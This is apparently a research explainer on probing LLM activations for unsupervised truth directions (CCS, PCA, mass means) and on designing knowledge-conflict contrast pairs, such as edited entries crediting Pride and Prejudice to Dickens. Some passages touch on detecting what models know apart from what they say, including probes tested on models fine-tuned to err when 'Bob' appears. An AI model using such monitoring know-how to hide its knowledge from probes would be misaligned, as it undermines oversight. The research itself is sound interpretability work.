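# Do unsupervised truth directions follow the passage or the pretrained fact?

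## Two answers to one question

A large language model that answers a question about a passage can draw on both what it learned in training and the passage itself. The two usually agree. Without a passage, a capable model asked "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" answers Jane Austen. But suppose the question follows an encyclopaedia entry about the novel in which someone has changed every "Jane Austen" to "Charles Dickens". The model's training still favours Austen, while the passage supports Dickens.

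Researchers call information stored in a model's weights *parametric knowledge* and information in the prompt *contextual knowledge*. The pretrained answer is the one the model gives without a passage (Austen), and the passage answer is the one supported by the text in the prompt (Dickens). A conflict item is a question with the edited entry, a consistent item is the same question with the unedited entry, and a closed-book item is the question alone.

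It is easy to observe which name the model prints, and studies that counted printed answers have found some that match the passage and some that match the pretrained fact. It is less clear what happens inside the model. Several methods look at the numbers that a model computes while it processes a statement, and find a direction along which true statements separate from false ones. Some of these methods need no examples labeled true or false. Given the Dickens entry, such a direction could rank either author as the truer answer, and it is hard to predict which.

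### Making the passage disagree

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced entity substitution, the usual way of producing such passages in bulk. The framework takes a triple (q, a, c) made up of a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. It replaces a with a new answer a′ everywhere in c and returns (q, a′, c′), where c′ is the edited passage.

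The framework first selects questions whose answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location. It identifies these with a named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names in text and sorts them by kind. A second program links the answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, which supplies other names for the entity. The framework then picks a replacement for the answer under one of four policies. The paper illustrates them with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose original answer is Saint Peter.

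| Policy | Source of the replacement | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of monthly page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | – |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
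| No substitution | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The last two columns come from human graders, who read 80 to 100 examples for each row. "Fluent" means the new name fits the sentence grammatically. "Correct" means a reader with the question and the altered passage picked the intended answer.

Only the corpus and popularity policies make good conflict items. Substituting an alias creates no conflict, since Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person. A type swap creates a conflict, but a passage in which the United Nations wrote *Pride and Prejudice* is nonsense, and a low truth score might reflect the nonsense rather than the conflict. Even under the corpus policy, readers missed the intended answer in 18% of cases, compared with 9% for unaltered passages, so a test built this way will include some passages that don't clearly support the intended answer.

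Longpre and colleagues compared outputs only on questions that the model had answered correctly when given the original passage. That filter is too weak for a study of pretrained answers, because a model can copy the right name from the passage without having learned it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first asked their questions without a passage, which does show what the model learned in pretraining.

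Xie and colleagues also objected to substitution itself, because the new answer can conflict with the rest of the passage. Replacing Washington D.C. with London produces a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and still mentions the Washington Monument. The running example has the same flaw. If the entry keeps the novel's publication date of January 1813, it credits the book to Dickens when he was less than a year old. Later datasets therefore tend to change more of the text. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a whole coherent passage supporting the wrong answer. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) alters one Wikidata fact and has a language model write a passage from the result. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar entities with fictitious ones throughout a document.

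Researchers still use plain substitution. *DisentQA* (2022) adopted the corpus policy to produce about 30,000 training examples, and Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) generated 99,094 items by the same principle in *Faithfulness-QA*. One of their examples has an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois". Another is a passage on the currency of the Maldives that, as printed, still contains the original answer after the swap to Sri Lanka, so items like it do not belong in a conflict set.

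### A score from the activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the activation at that layer and position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each activation can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where "direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning. Researchers commonly use the activation at the last token of a statement, often the full stop, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's activation can draw on everything before it.

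To score a statement x, take its activation h(x) at the chosen layer, subtract the mean activation μ of the dataset, and project the result onto a vector w:

s(x) = w · (h(x) − μ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A positive score classifies the statement as true, and a negative score classifies it as false. Poulis and colleagues turn the score into a probability with a logistic function and define w, one vector for each layer, as the truth direction. The methods differ in how they choose w. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and principal component analysis (PCA) choose it without labels, while the mass-mean method needs them.

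Projecting an activation onto w discards almost everything in it, since changes at right angles to w don't affect the score. The activations after the Dickens entry could therefore encode both that the text supports Dickens and that training favours Austen, while the score along a given w reflects only one of these facts.

There is decent evidence that such directions capture something more general than the topic of the statements used to find them. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fitted directions on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Accuracy exceeded 95% in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. They also added a mass-mean direction from statements about cities to the activations of false translations, which moved the 13-billion-parameter model's true-or-false output 85% of the way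 towards its output for true translations.

Poulis and colleagues fitted directions on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onwards these separated true from false almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, the same directions ranked negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, and the reversal disappeared only in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the assumption that every model has a truth direction. The term "truth direction" is best taken to describe how a vector behaves on the data used to fit it, and its behavior on other data has to be measured.

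Why training produces such a direction is an open question. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one mechanism in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the tokens that followed. If larger models work this way, the separation is useful because it helps predict what kind of text comes next. It is then less obvious that the separation should keep matching memorised facts when the surrounding text contradicts them.

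### What the test asks

One can test this by placing the edited entry before two statements, "Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" and "Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*", and scoring both. The direction follows the passage on this item if the Dickens statement scores higher, and the pretrained answer if the Austen statement does. The question is whether, over many conflict items, the score favours the passage answer, the pretrained answer or neither. "Neither" covers both a ranking at chance level and a direction that responds to something irrelevant, such as the length of the name.

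Consistent items cannot show which source a direction follows, because the passage and the pretrained fact give the same answer there. The direction must therefore be tested on conflict items, but it can be fitted on either kind. Fitting it on consistent items and applying it unchanged to conflict items is a case of transfer. Nobody appears to have published exactly this test in either version, although *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related question, whether a model takes an asserted premise as true or relies on its own assessment of it.

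The answer matters most for methods that work without labels. A conventional truth classifier needs statements that people have already labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS for cases where nobody can supply those labels. They argued that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Their goal was to discover "what language models know, distinct from what they say".

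CCS relies on logic instead of labels: exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a question. Truth satisfies this constraint, and so does support from the passage. For example, the edited entry supports only "Yes" as the answer to "Did Charles Dickens write *Pride and Prejudice*?", although training favours "No". Because both readings satisfy the constraint, much depends on their salience, meaning how strongly each separates the paired answers in the activations.

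Newer label-free methods face the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task designed to make its method fail, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing because a pretrained model has no reason to link a poem's quality to the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns of the opposite case, in which a dataset contains features that are more salient to the model than truthfulness and that people fail to notice. Whether the passage supports a statement could plausibly be such a feature.

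Burns and colleagues tested one kind of misleading prompt. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most of their models withstood this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This supports the idea that a probe can stay accurate when a model's outputs become less accurate. However, the wrong answers were to *other* questions. The prompt contained no passage with an answer to the real question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would follow such a passage or the pretrained fact.

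Someone might use a truth score to vet claims from a report that no one can check. If the direction follows the passage, a false report raises the scores of its false claims. If it follows the pretrained answer, the score offers some protection against a forged report, but an accurate report of something that changed after the model's training will also score lower. Either kind of score could be useful to someone who knows which kind it is, and which is preferable depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) make a similar argument about outputs in *Task Matters*, where they say that some tasks call for the context, some for the model's own knowledge and some for both.

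### Outputs, scores and facts

A model's printed answer, the truth direction's score and the actual truth can differ. A model told to "Answer from the passage only" may print "Charles Dickens" while its activations still place the Austen statement further towards the true side. Marks and Tegmark similarly exclude compliance from their notion of truth. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt has followed the instruction, but the statement is still false. Poulis and colleagues also distinguish the truth of a statement in the input, which they probe, from the correctness of the model's own output, which other researchers probe with similar tools.

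The pretrained answer can also be false. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities, without any passage, it answered 50.8% correctly and 48.7% wrongly. This test keeps only the items on which the pretrained answer is true. That simplifies the scoring by leaving two candidates on each item instead of three, but it also means that a score favouring Austen does not show that the direction tracks truth. The direction might track whatever the weights hold, right or wrong, or what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate common belief from truth.

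A simpler possibility is that the direction tracks how probable the text is, since "Austen" and "*Pride and Prejudice*" often occur together. Marks and Tegmark have some evidence against this. Directions they fitted on probable versus improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where the probable wording tends to be false, as it does in many negated sentences. Separating truth from the pretrained answer would require a different set of questions, ones the model gets wrong closed-book, each paired with a passage that contains the right answer.

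## Building the contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two versions of one input that differ only in the appended verdict or answer, so that one is true and the other false. CCS and the PCA direction are both fitted to such pairs, and how the pairs are written can determine the result before any fitting starts. The steps, in order, are to find questions the model can answer from memory, edit the passages, check the edits, write the pairs, and split them into training and test sets.

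### Choosing and editing the passages

The screen has to be closed-book, and it has to require more than one right answer. Xie and colleagues had each model write supporting background along with its answer and discarded replies of "Unknown". They then gave the model that background as a passage and asked the question again. On PopQA, Llama2-70B changed its answer on 2.3% of items and Vicuna-33B on 16.6%. They dropped these items because the original answers were apparently not firm.

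Varying the wording of the question is another way to test firmness. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 prompts for each dataset, and the accuracy of the models' own answers had an average standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across prompts. The running example could therefore also be posed as "Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*" and "*Pride and Prejudice* is a novel by", and kept only if every reply is Jane Austen. If the pairs will end in "Yes" or "No", the model should also answer "No" when asked, without a passage, whether Charles Dickens wrote the book.

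This screening discards most questions. Llama2-7B answered 24.1% of PopQA correctly in Xie and colleagues' closed-book test. At that rate, about 4,150 questions would leave 1,000, the number that Burns and colleagues sampled from most of their datasets. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) kept only questions that their model had answered correctly and whose answer was a named entity. That removed 70–80% of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, even though their model could read retrieved passages. The questions that pass a closed-book screen will mostly cover well-known facts, and results on them may not extend to facts that the model barely remembers.

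*Accept or Repair* (2026) uses two existing sets of passages. NQ-Original contains unedited Natural Questions passages, and NQ-Swap contains versions of them edited by entity substitution. Together they supply consistent and conflict items for the same questions, but the items still need the closed-book screen.

Replacing one string in a passage changes too little. Swapping "Jane Austen" for "Charles Dickens" leaves "Austen's" and "she" in place. *COFFEQA* (2026) therefore prompts a language model to change "grammatically-dependent references" to the old answer as well, and to leave everything else alone. Replacement can also change too much. Ju and colleagues' program turned the Chicago White Sox into the "Amritsar White Sox", and swapping the authors' names would turn the Jane Austen Society into the Charles Dickens Society.

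Ju and colleagues accept a new name only if it doesn't already appear in the original passage and is between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the old name. Otherwise, replacing Austen with Dickens in an entry that compares the two would leave Dickens compared with himself. All 200 items in their audit passed the automated checks, but they drew the items from only one of their two source datasets, and the faulty Maldives passage came from the other. They note that the checks don't assess grammar or naturalness, so a person still has to read some of the passages.

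Software can do part of the work of checking that a passage supports the intended answer. Xie and colleagues confirmed that each passage supported its own answer with an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text implies another. They found it 99% accurate on 200 hand-checked examples. For this test, the classifier should run a second time on each edited passage to confirm that the text no longer supports Austen. Both members of a pair share the same passage, so the effect of any remaining clumsy wording should mostly cancel when they are compared.

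### Three ways to write a pair

With the edited entry in front, the running example can take any of three forms.

| Format | First member ends | Second member ends | What differs besides truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | Did Charles Dickens write *Pride and Prejudice*? Yes | Did Charles Dickens write *Pride and Prejudice*? No | The last word, in the same way in every pair |
| Two answers | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? Charles Dickens | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? Jane Austen | The name: its length, its fame, its association with the novel, its presence in the passage |
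| Negation | Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. | Charles Dickens did not write *Pride and Prejudice*. | The negation and the length of the sentence |

The Yes/No format is the cleanest because the candidate's name is the same in both versions of the pair. Schouten and colleagues use a very similar format, in which a statement "is correct" or "is incorrect", and read the activation at that final word.

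In the two-answer format, differences between the names can look like a preference between sources. Dickens appears in the edited passage and Austen doesn't, so a direction that detects repeated names would seem to follow the passage. A direction that tracks how probable the text is would favour Austen, and so would seem to follow the pretrained answer. The choice of replacement can make this second problem worse. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) pick the three replacements to which the model assigns the lowest probability, to be sure that it never learned them as answers. That suits their study of printed answers, but in a two-answer pair it widens the probability gap between the names. The replacement's fame matters too, since Longpre and colleagues found that their model was more likely to print popular substitutes, at least on questions whose answers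 had appeared in its training set. Their popularity policy lets an experimenter choose a replacement about as famous as the original.

A multiple-choice template removes most of these differences. For topic classification, Burns and colleagues listed two labels as "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", then ended one input in each pair with "choice 1" and the other with "choice 2". With this template, both inputs in the Dickens and Austen pair would contain both names and differ only in the final number.

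Negation pairs keep the name constant but depend on how the model processes "not". This is a weakness, given the reversed rankings that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), as summarised by Schouten and colleagues, also found that truth probes failed on negated versions of their data, even when the training set included negated statements. If a negation pair gives an odd result, it is hard to tell whether the conflict or the negation caused it. The Yes/No format is therefore the better default, and the multiple-choice template is a useful check on it.

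### How subtracting the mean can erase the signal

Before fitting, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of all first members from each first member, then do the same for the second members. This is meant to remove whatever distinguishes "Yes" endings from "No" endings in general, but it also removes any other difference that is the same in every pair. If the passage answer always comes first, the subtraction therefore removes the consistent difference between passage answers and their alternatives.

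Suppose that one coordinate of the activation carries passage support. It is near +1 for the answer that the passage supports and near −1 for the other. Here are four invented conflict items in the two-answer format:

| Passage answer / pretrained answer | Values of the coordinate | Difference, passage answer always first | The same after subtraction | Difference, last two pairs reversed | The same after subtraction |
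|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens / Austen | 1.2 / −1.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Rome / Paris | 0.8 / −1.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rembrandt / Leonardo | 1.1 / −1.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Brazil / Japan | 0.9 / −1.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

When the passage answer always comes first, the first members have a mean of 1.0 and the second members have a mean of −1.0. Subtracting these means reduces a consistent gap of about 2 to 0.2 or less, with mixed signs. The signal was clear in the raw activations, but no method that works on the subtracted ones can recover it. The mass-mean direction, which is the difference between the two group means, becomes the zero vector because both means are now zero.

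Reversing the order in two of the four pairs solves the problem, because both group means are then zero and subtracting them changes nothing. The sign of each difference then shows which member of the pair holds the passage answer.

In general, let f be the fraction of pairs with the passage answer first, and let the coordinate be exactly +1 or −1. Its mean over the first members is 2f − 1, and its variance after subtraction is

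1 − (2f − 1)² = 4f(1 − f).

All of the variance remains at f = 0.5, only 36% at f = 0.9, and none at f = 1. In a large set, a coin toss for each item is good enough. With 600 pairs, f will nearly always fall between 0.45 and 0.55, where at least 99% of the variance remains.

This problem is worse when the training set mixes consistent and conflict items. If the passage answer always comes first, passage support is again constant and disappears. But the first answer matches the pretrained answer only on consistent items, so the pretrained signal varies and remains. The experimenter would find a direction that follows the pretrained answer, purely because of how they ordered the answers within each pair. Always putting the pretrained answer first would produce the opposite finding. It is safest to put each answer first in exactly half of the items of each type.

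In the Yes/No format, the first member of each pair always ends in "Yes", so the candidate named in the question has to vary. If every question asks about the passage answer, the passage always supports "Yes", and a direction that follows the passage can't be distinguished from one that favors "Yes". The simplest remedy is to ask about both names for every item, "Did Charles Dickens write *Pride and Prejudice*?" and "Did Jane Austen write *Pride and Prejudice*?", each with a "Yes" and a "No" version. Burns and colleagues took equivalent precautions, balancing the labels in their datasets and, in their topic-classification tasks, randomly assigning the correct label to choice 1 or choice 2.

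Subtraction does not protect against a property that varies from item to item. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added "Banana" to a random half of a set of movie-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA then separated the prompts by the added word, and its accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. CCS did the same from many of its random starting points. Both members of each pair contained the same word, so a feature of the passage may not cancel even when both members share it. The wording of the question, the length of the passage and the method of editing should therefore not differ systematically between items where "Yes" is right and items where it is wrong.

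### The items a full test needs

On conflict items, the passage always contradicts the pretrained fact, so these items alone cannot show which one a direction follows. A full test therefore also includes items where one source is absent or both agree. *DisentQA* built a similar set from each of its questions by pairing it with the original passage, an edited one, an empty one and a random one. The table lists the statements to score. In the Yes/No format, each statement becomes a question with two verdicts.

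| Item type | Candidate author | Passage supports it? | Pretraining supports it? | What the item isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, original entry | Austen | Yes | Yes | Whether the direction separates true from false at all |
| | Dickens | No | No | |
| Consistent, alias in the entry | Austen | Yes | Yes | The effect of editing without a conflict |
| | Dickens | No | No | |
| Conflict, edited entry | Dickens | Yes | No | Which source the score favours |
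| | Austen | No | Yes | |
| Closed-book | Austen | No passage | Yes | The pretrained answer alone |
| | Dickens | No passage | No | |
| Invented novel | The author named in the passage | Yes | No pretrained answer | Passage support alone |
| | Another name from the passage | No | No pretrained answer | |
| Third answer, edited entry | Thomas Egerton | No | No | The score of an answer that neither source supports |

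Editing an entry to call the author "Miss Austen" throughout creates no conflict, since the alias refers to the same person. If the score for Austen falls as far after this edit as it does after the switch to Dickens, the conflict isn't what lowered it. An alias can also change a model's printed answers. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with aliases, their model gave neither the original name nor the alias at least 15% of the time, on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Strict marking explains part of this, since in 40% of the cases they sampled the reply was a form of the original answer.

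Closed-book items show whether the direction separates the two names without a passage. They also have less text than the other items, and Schouten and colleagues found that even irrelevant context often changed a probe's output. So adding a version with an unrelated passage before the question, like the random passages in *DisentQA*, would show how much of a change comes from having any passage at all.

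Items about invented entities leave the model with nothing to remember. The passage might describe *The Tallow Road*, a made-up novel by a made-up author. Half of the data Schouten and colleagues used is similar, consisting of statements about a picture the model cannot see, such as whether the children in it are wet. If a direction separates the supported author from another name on these items but favours Austen on conflict items, it can register passage support, but the pretrained fact outweighs that support when the two disagree. If it also fails on the invented novel, the simpler explanation is that it doesn't register what the passage supports.

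A third answer, supported by neither the passage nor the pretrained fact, serves as a baseline for the other two. Tighidet and colleagues sort printed answers similarly. After the false statement "Paris is the capital of Italy", they count "Italy" as contextual, "France" as parametric and "Spain" as neither. With truth scores, suppose Dickens ranks above Austen under the edited entry. If Austen scores no higher than the third answer, the scores show no effect of the pretrained fact. If Austen scores between the third answer and Dickens, that suggests both the passage and the pretrained fact influence the scores.

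The best third candidate is someone the passage already mentions. Thomas Egerton published *Pride and Prejudice*, so an encyclopaedia entry is likely to name him. A direction that merely detects repeated names would score him as high as Dickens. Negating the passage would be a complementary check. Chen and colleagues did this as well as substituting entities, for instance changing "won" to "did not win". An entry stating that Jane Austen did not write the novel would still contain her name but would no longer support her as the author.

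### Splitting by question

Burns and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 40%. Here the split has to be by question, so that every version of the Austen question (both candidates, all item types and all wordings) is on the same side. With 600 training pairs and 4,096 numbers in each activation, some direction will usually reproduce almost any assignment of "true" and "false" to those pairs. A direction can therefore fit the training questions one by one, and only its scores on new questions show whether it generalizes.

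Questions can also share a passage. Ju and colleagues took 87,599 questions from a dataset with 19,035 distinct passages, an average of between four and five questions per passage, and assigned the finished items to training and test sets at random. With this split, other versions of a test passage will often have appeared in training. All questions about one passage should therefore go in the same set.

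Shared answers are harder to avoid, because famous names recur. Longpre and colleagues tested their question-answering model separately on questions whose answers had appeared in its training set and questions whose answers had not. Among replies that gave either the original or the substitute answer, 27.1% gave the original when it had appeared in training and 1.5% when it had not. Their model was fully trained on those answers, which a linear probe does not require, but a probe could still learn that statements naming Dickens tend to be supported. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of test question would reveal this.

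## Fitting a direction with CCS, principal components and mass means

All three methods work on the same data. The model reads both members of every contrast pair, and the experimenter saves one activation from each: h⁺ᵢ from the member of pair i that ends in "Yes", and h⁻ᵢ from the member that ends in "No". The experimenter then subtracts each group's mean:

x⁺ᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − μ⁺ and x⁻ᵢ = h⁻ᵢ − μ⁻

In a simplified picture of the activations, h⁺ᵢ is the sum of three parts: cᵢ, which comes from the passage and question; u, which comes from the word "Yes"; and tᵢv, where v is a fixed vector and tᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if it is wrong. The other member of the pair, h⁻ᵢ, is cᵢ + u′ − tᵢv, where u′ comes from the word "No". If "Yes" is right in half of the pairs, the tᵢv parts average to zero, so μ⁺ is the mean of the cᵢ plus u, and μ⁻ is the same mean plus u′. Subtracting these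 means removes u and u′, so the difference x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ is exactly 2tᵢv. Without the subtraction, every difference would also contain u − u′, which is unrelated to truth and may be much larger than v.

Burns and colleagues compute separate means for each prompt wording, and for each dataset when they transfer a direction between datasets. But real activations contain more than three parts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction removes the most salient difference between the members, and the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. On a conflict item, even "the right answer" is ambiguous, because tᵢ could record what the passage supports or what the model learned in training.

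### Contrast-consistent search

CCS fits a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. The probe turns an activation x into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector θ is the truth direction, and b is an offset. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the two members, the loss for one pair is

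L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The consistency term, (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is zero when at least one of them is 0.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
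| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss. With both terms, a probe that ignores the activations does best by always outputting 0.4, for a loss of 0.20.

If the top two rows are scores for "Did Charles Dickens write *Pride and Prejudice*?" after the edited entry, the probe in the top row follows the passage and the probe below it follows the pretrained fact. Both have a loss of 0.05, so the loss does not favor either one. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss.

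To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for the top row and 0.15 for the row below it. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means true or false, so that has to be chosen separately. They train ten probes, each from a random unit vector and for 1,000 passes over the data, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression, which is fitted with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the five that processes text strictly from left to right as current chat models do, CCS reached 61.7% and logistic regression 78.1%. So on that model, CCS missed much of the information that a classifier fitted with labels could use.

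A low training loss also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new questions. In later reruns of CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, the test loss sometimes exceeded 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. These probes often gave "Yes" and "No" both high or both low probabilities. They still classified well because the correct answer in each pair usually had the more extreme score.

### The first principal component

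The PCA direction needs no training loop. It is the unit vector w along which the pair differences dᵢ = x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ vary most:

w = the unit vector that maximises the variance of w · dᵢ

This definition does not involve truth. Suppose the differences are +2 or −2 along one axis, depending on which verdict is right, and +3 or −3 along another, depending on something unrelated. The variances are 4 and 9, so the first principal component is the unrelated axis, and it predicts the right verdict only at chance. If the variances were swapped, the first principal component would be the truth axis.

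PCA does have a bias towards features that flip within a pair. EleutherAI, a research group that published a follow-up to CCS in 2024, showed this with a standard identity. If A and B are the scores of the two members along some direction, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Let A and B each have a variance of 1. A feature that is identical in both members, such as the topic of the passage, adds nothing to the variance of the differences. A feature with unrelated values in the two members adds 2, and one with exactly opposite values adds 4. The PCA direction therefore favours large features that reverse between "Yes" and "No". Truth and passage support both reverse, and the calculation separates them only by size.

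Variance is also a somewhat arbitrary way to rank directions. Burns and colleagues note that one could scale up a direction in the activations and shrink the next layer's weights on it to compensate, without changing the model's behavior. That direction would then have a larger variance and could become the first component. Using the first component still came close to CCS in their experiments, at 70.1%.

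### Mass means and the choice of labels

Unlike CCS and PCA, the mass-mean method requires labels. Given a set of activations that someone has marked true or false, Marks and Tegmark define

θ_mm = μ_true − μ_false

where the two means run over the true and the false statements. For contrast pairs, this is the same as the average of tᵢdᵢ, the pair differences with their signs set by the label tᵢ. PCA can do without the labels because a variance squares each difference, and squaring removes the sign.

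On consistent items, labels taken from the passage and labels taken from the facts produce the same vector. For example, "Did Jane Austen write *Pride and Prejudice*? Yes" is true both according to the unedited entry and in fact. On conflict items, the experimenter has to choose whether to label the Dickens "Yes" as true, following the passage, or false, following the facts. If every statement in the set concerns one of these two names, switching labels swaps the two groups and exactly reverses the mass-mean direction. A mass-mean direction fitted on conflict items therefore can't show which source the model follows, because the experimenter has already picked one. It is useful as a reference vector to compare with the directions that CCS and PCA find.

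Marks and Tegmark also use a corrected version:

θ_corrected = Σ⁻¹ θ_mm

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's own mean. It records how the coordinates vary together for reasons other than truth. An invented example with two coordinates shows what the correction does. Let true and false statements differ by 2 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second. Let an unrelated feature, with a variance of 1, move both coordinates together, and add independent noise with a variance of 0.5 to each. Then

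θ_mm = (2, 0), Σ = [1.5, 1; 1, 1.5] and Σ⁻¹θ_mm = (2.4, −1.6)

The corrected vector gives the second coordinate a negative weight, which cancels much of the unrelated feature. With normally distributed noise, accuracy rises from about 79% to about 86%. The method is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s.

The correction depends on how features vary together in the fitting data, so Marks and Tegmark apply it only when they test on the same dataset and use the plain version elsewhere. The same rule suits this test, since edited passages could change those relationships. The correction also requires inverting the matrix Σ, which has no inverse here because the 1,200 activations from 600 training pairs give it a rank of at most 1,198 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The experimenter would have to reduce the number of dimensions or add a small constant to the diagonal.

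The choice of method makes little difference to accuracy in most comparisons. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean directions did worse than CCS and logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and about equally well on the larger models. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a support vector machine, another classifier trained on labels, were the most accurate, with mass means somewhat behind. EleutherAI tested directions on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Averaged over all layers, mass means reached an AUROC of 0.63 and PCA 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and chance is 0.5.

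The methods' directions all classified true and false translations about equally well, but they differed much more in how strongly they affected the model. When Marks and Tegmark added a CCS direction to the activations of false translations, the 13-billion-parameter model's output moved only 31% of the way towards the opposite verdict, compared with 85% for the mass-mean direction fitted on the same statements. For true translations the figures were 73% and 97%. A CCS direction can therefore track truth even if the model uses it rather little, which is a reason to fit a mass-mean direction even when the question is about unsupervised ones.

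### Choosing the layer and the token

Burns and colleagues mostly read the last token in the last layer, but middle layers worked better for two of their models, T5 and UnifiedQA. UnifiedQA has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. When the misleading series of wrongly answered questions came first, CCS kept its accuracy on the encoder but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder. The accuracy of the printed answers fell by a similar amount, so a direction from a late layer may partly reflect what the model is about to print. In a conflict test, such a direction could seem to follow the passage only because the model is about to copy from it.

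Marks and Tegmark located the relevant activations by patching, or copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They saved the activations from a prompt ending in the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", inserted the saved activations one at a time, and recorded how far each one moved the output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop, and the very end of the prompt. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose the full stop in layer 15. The same procedure would work with a conflict item and its consistent twin, provided the two passages have the same number of tokens.

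The choice of token matters most for PCA. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, fitted directions at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, at both the answer token and the full stop after it. On statements about cities, PCA scored 99% at the answer and 51% at the full stop. The second principal component still scored 97% at the full stop, so the information was present, but a feature with more variance had become the first component. On number comparisons, truth had moved to the fourth component.

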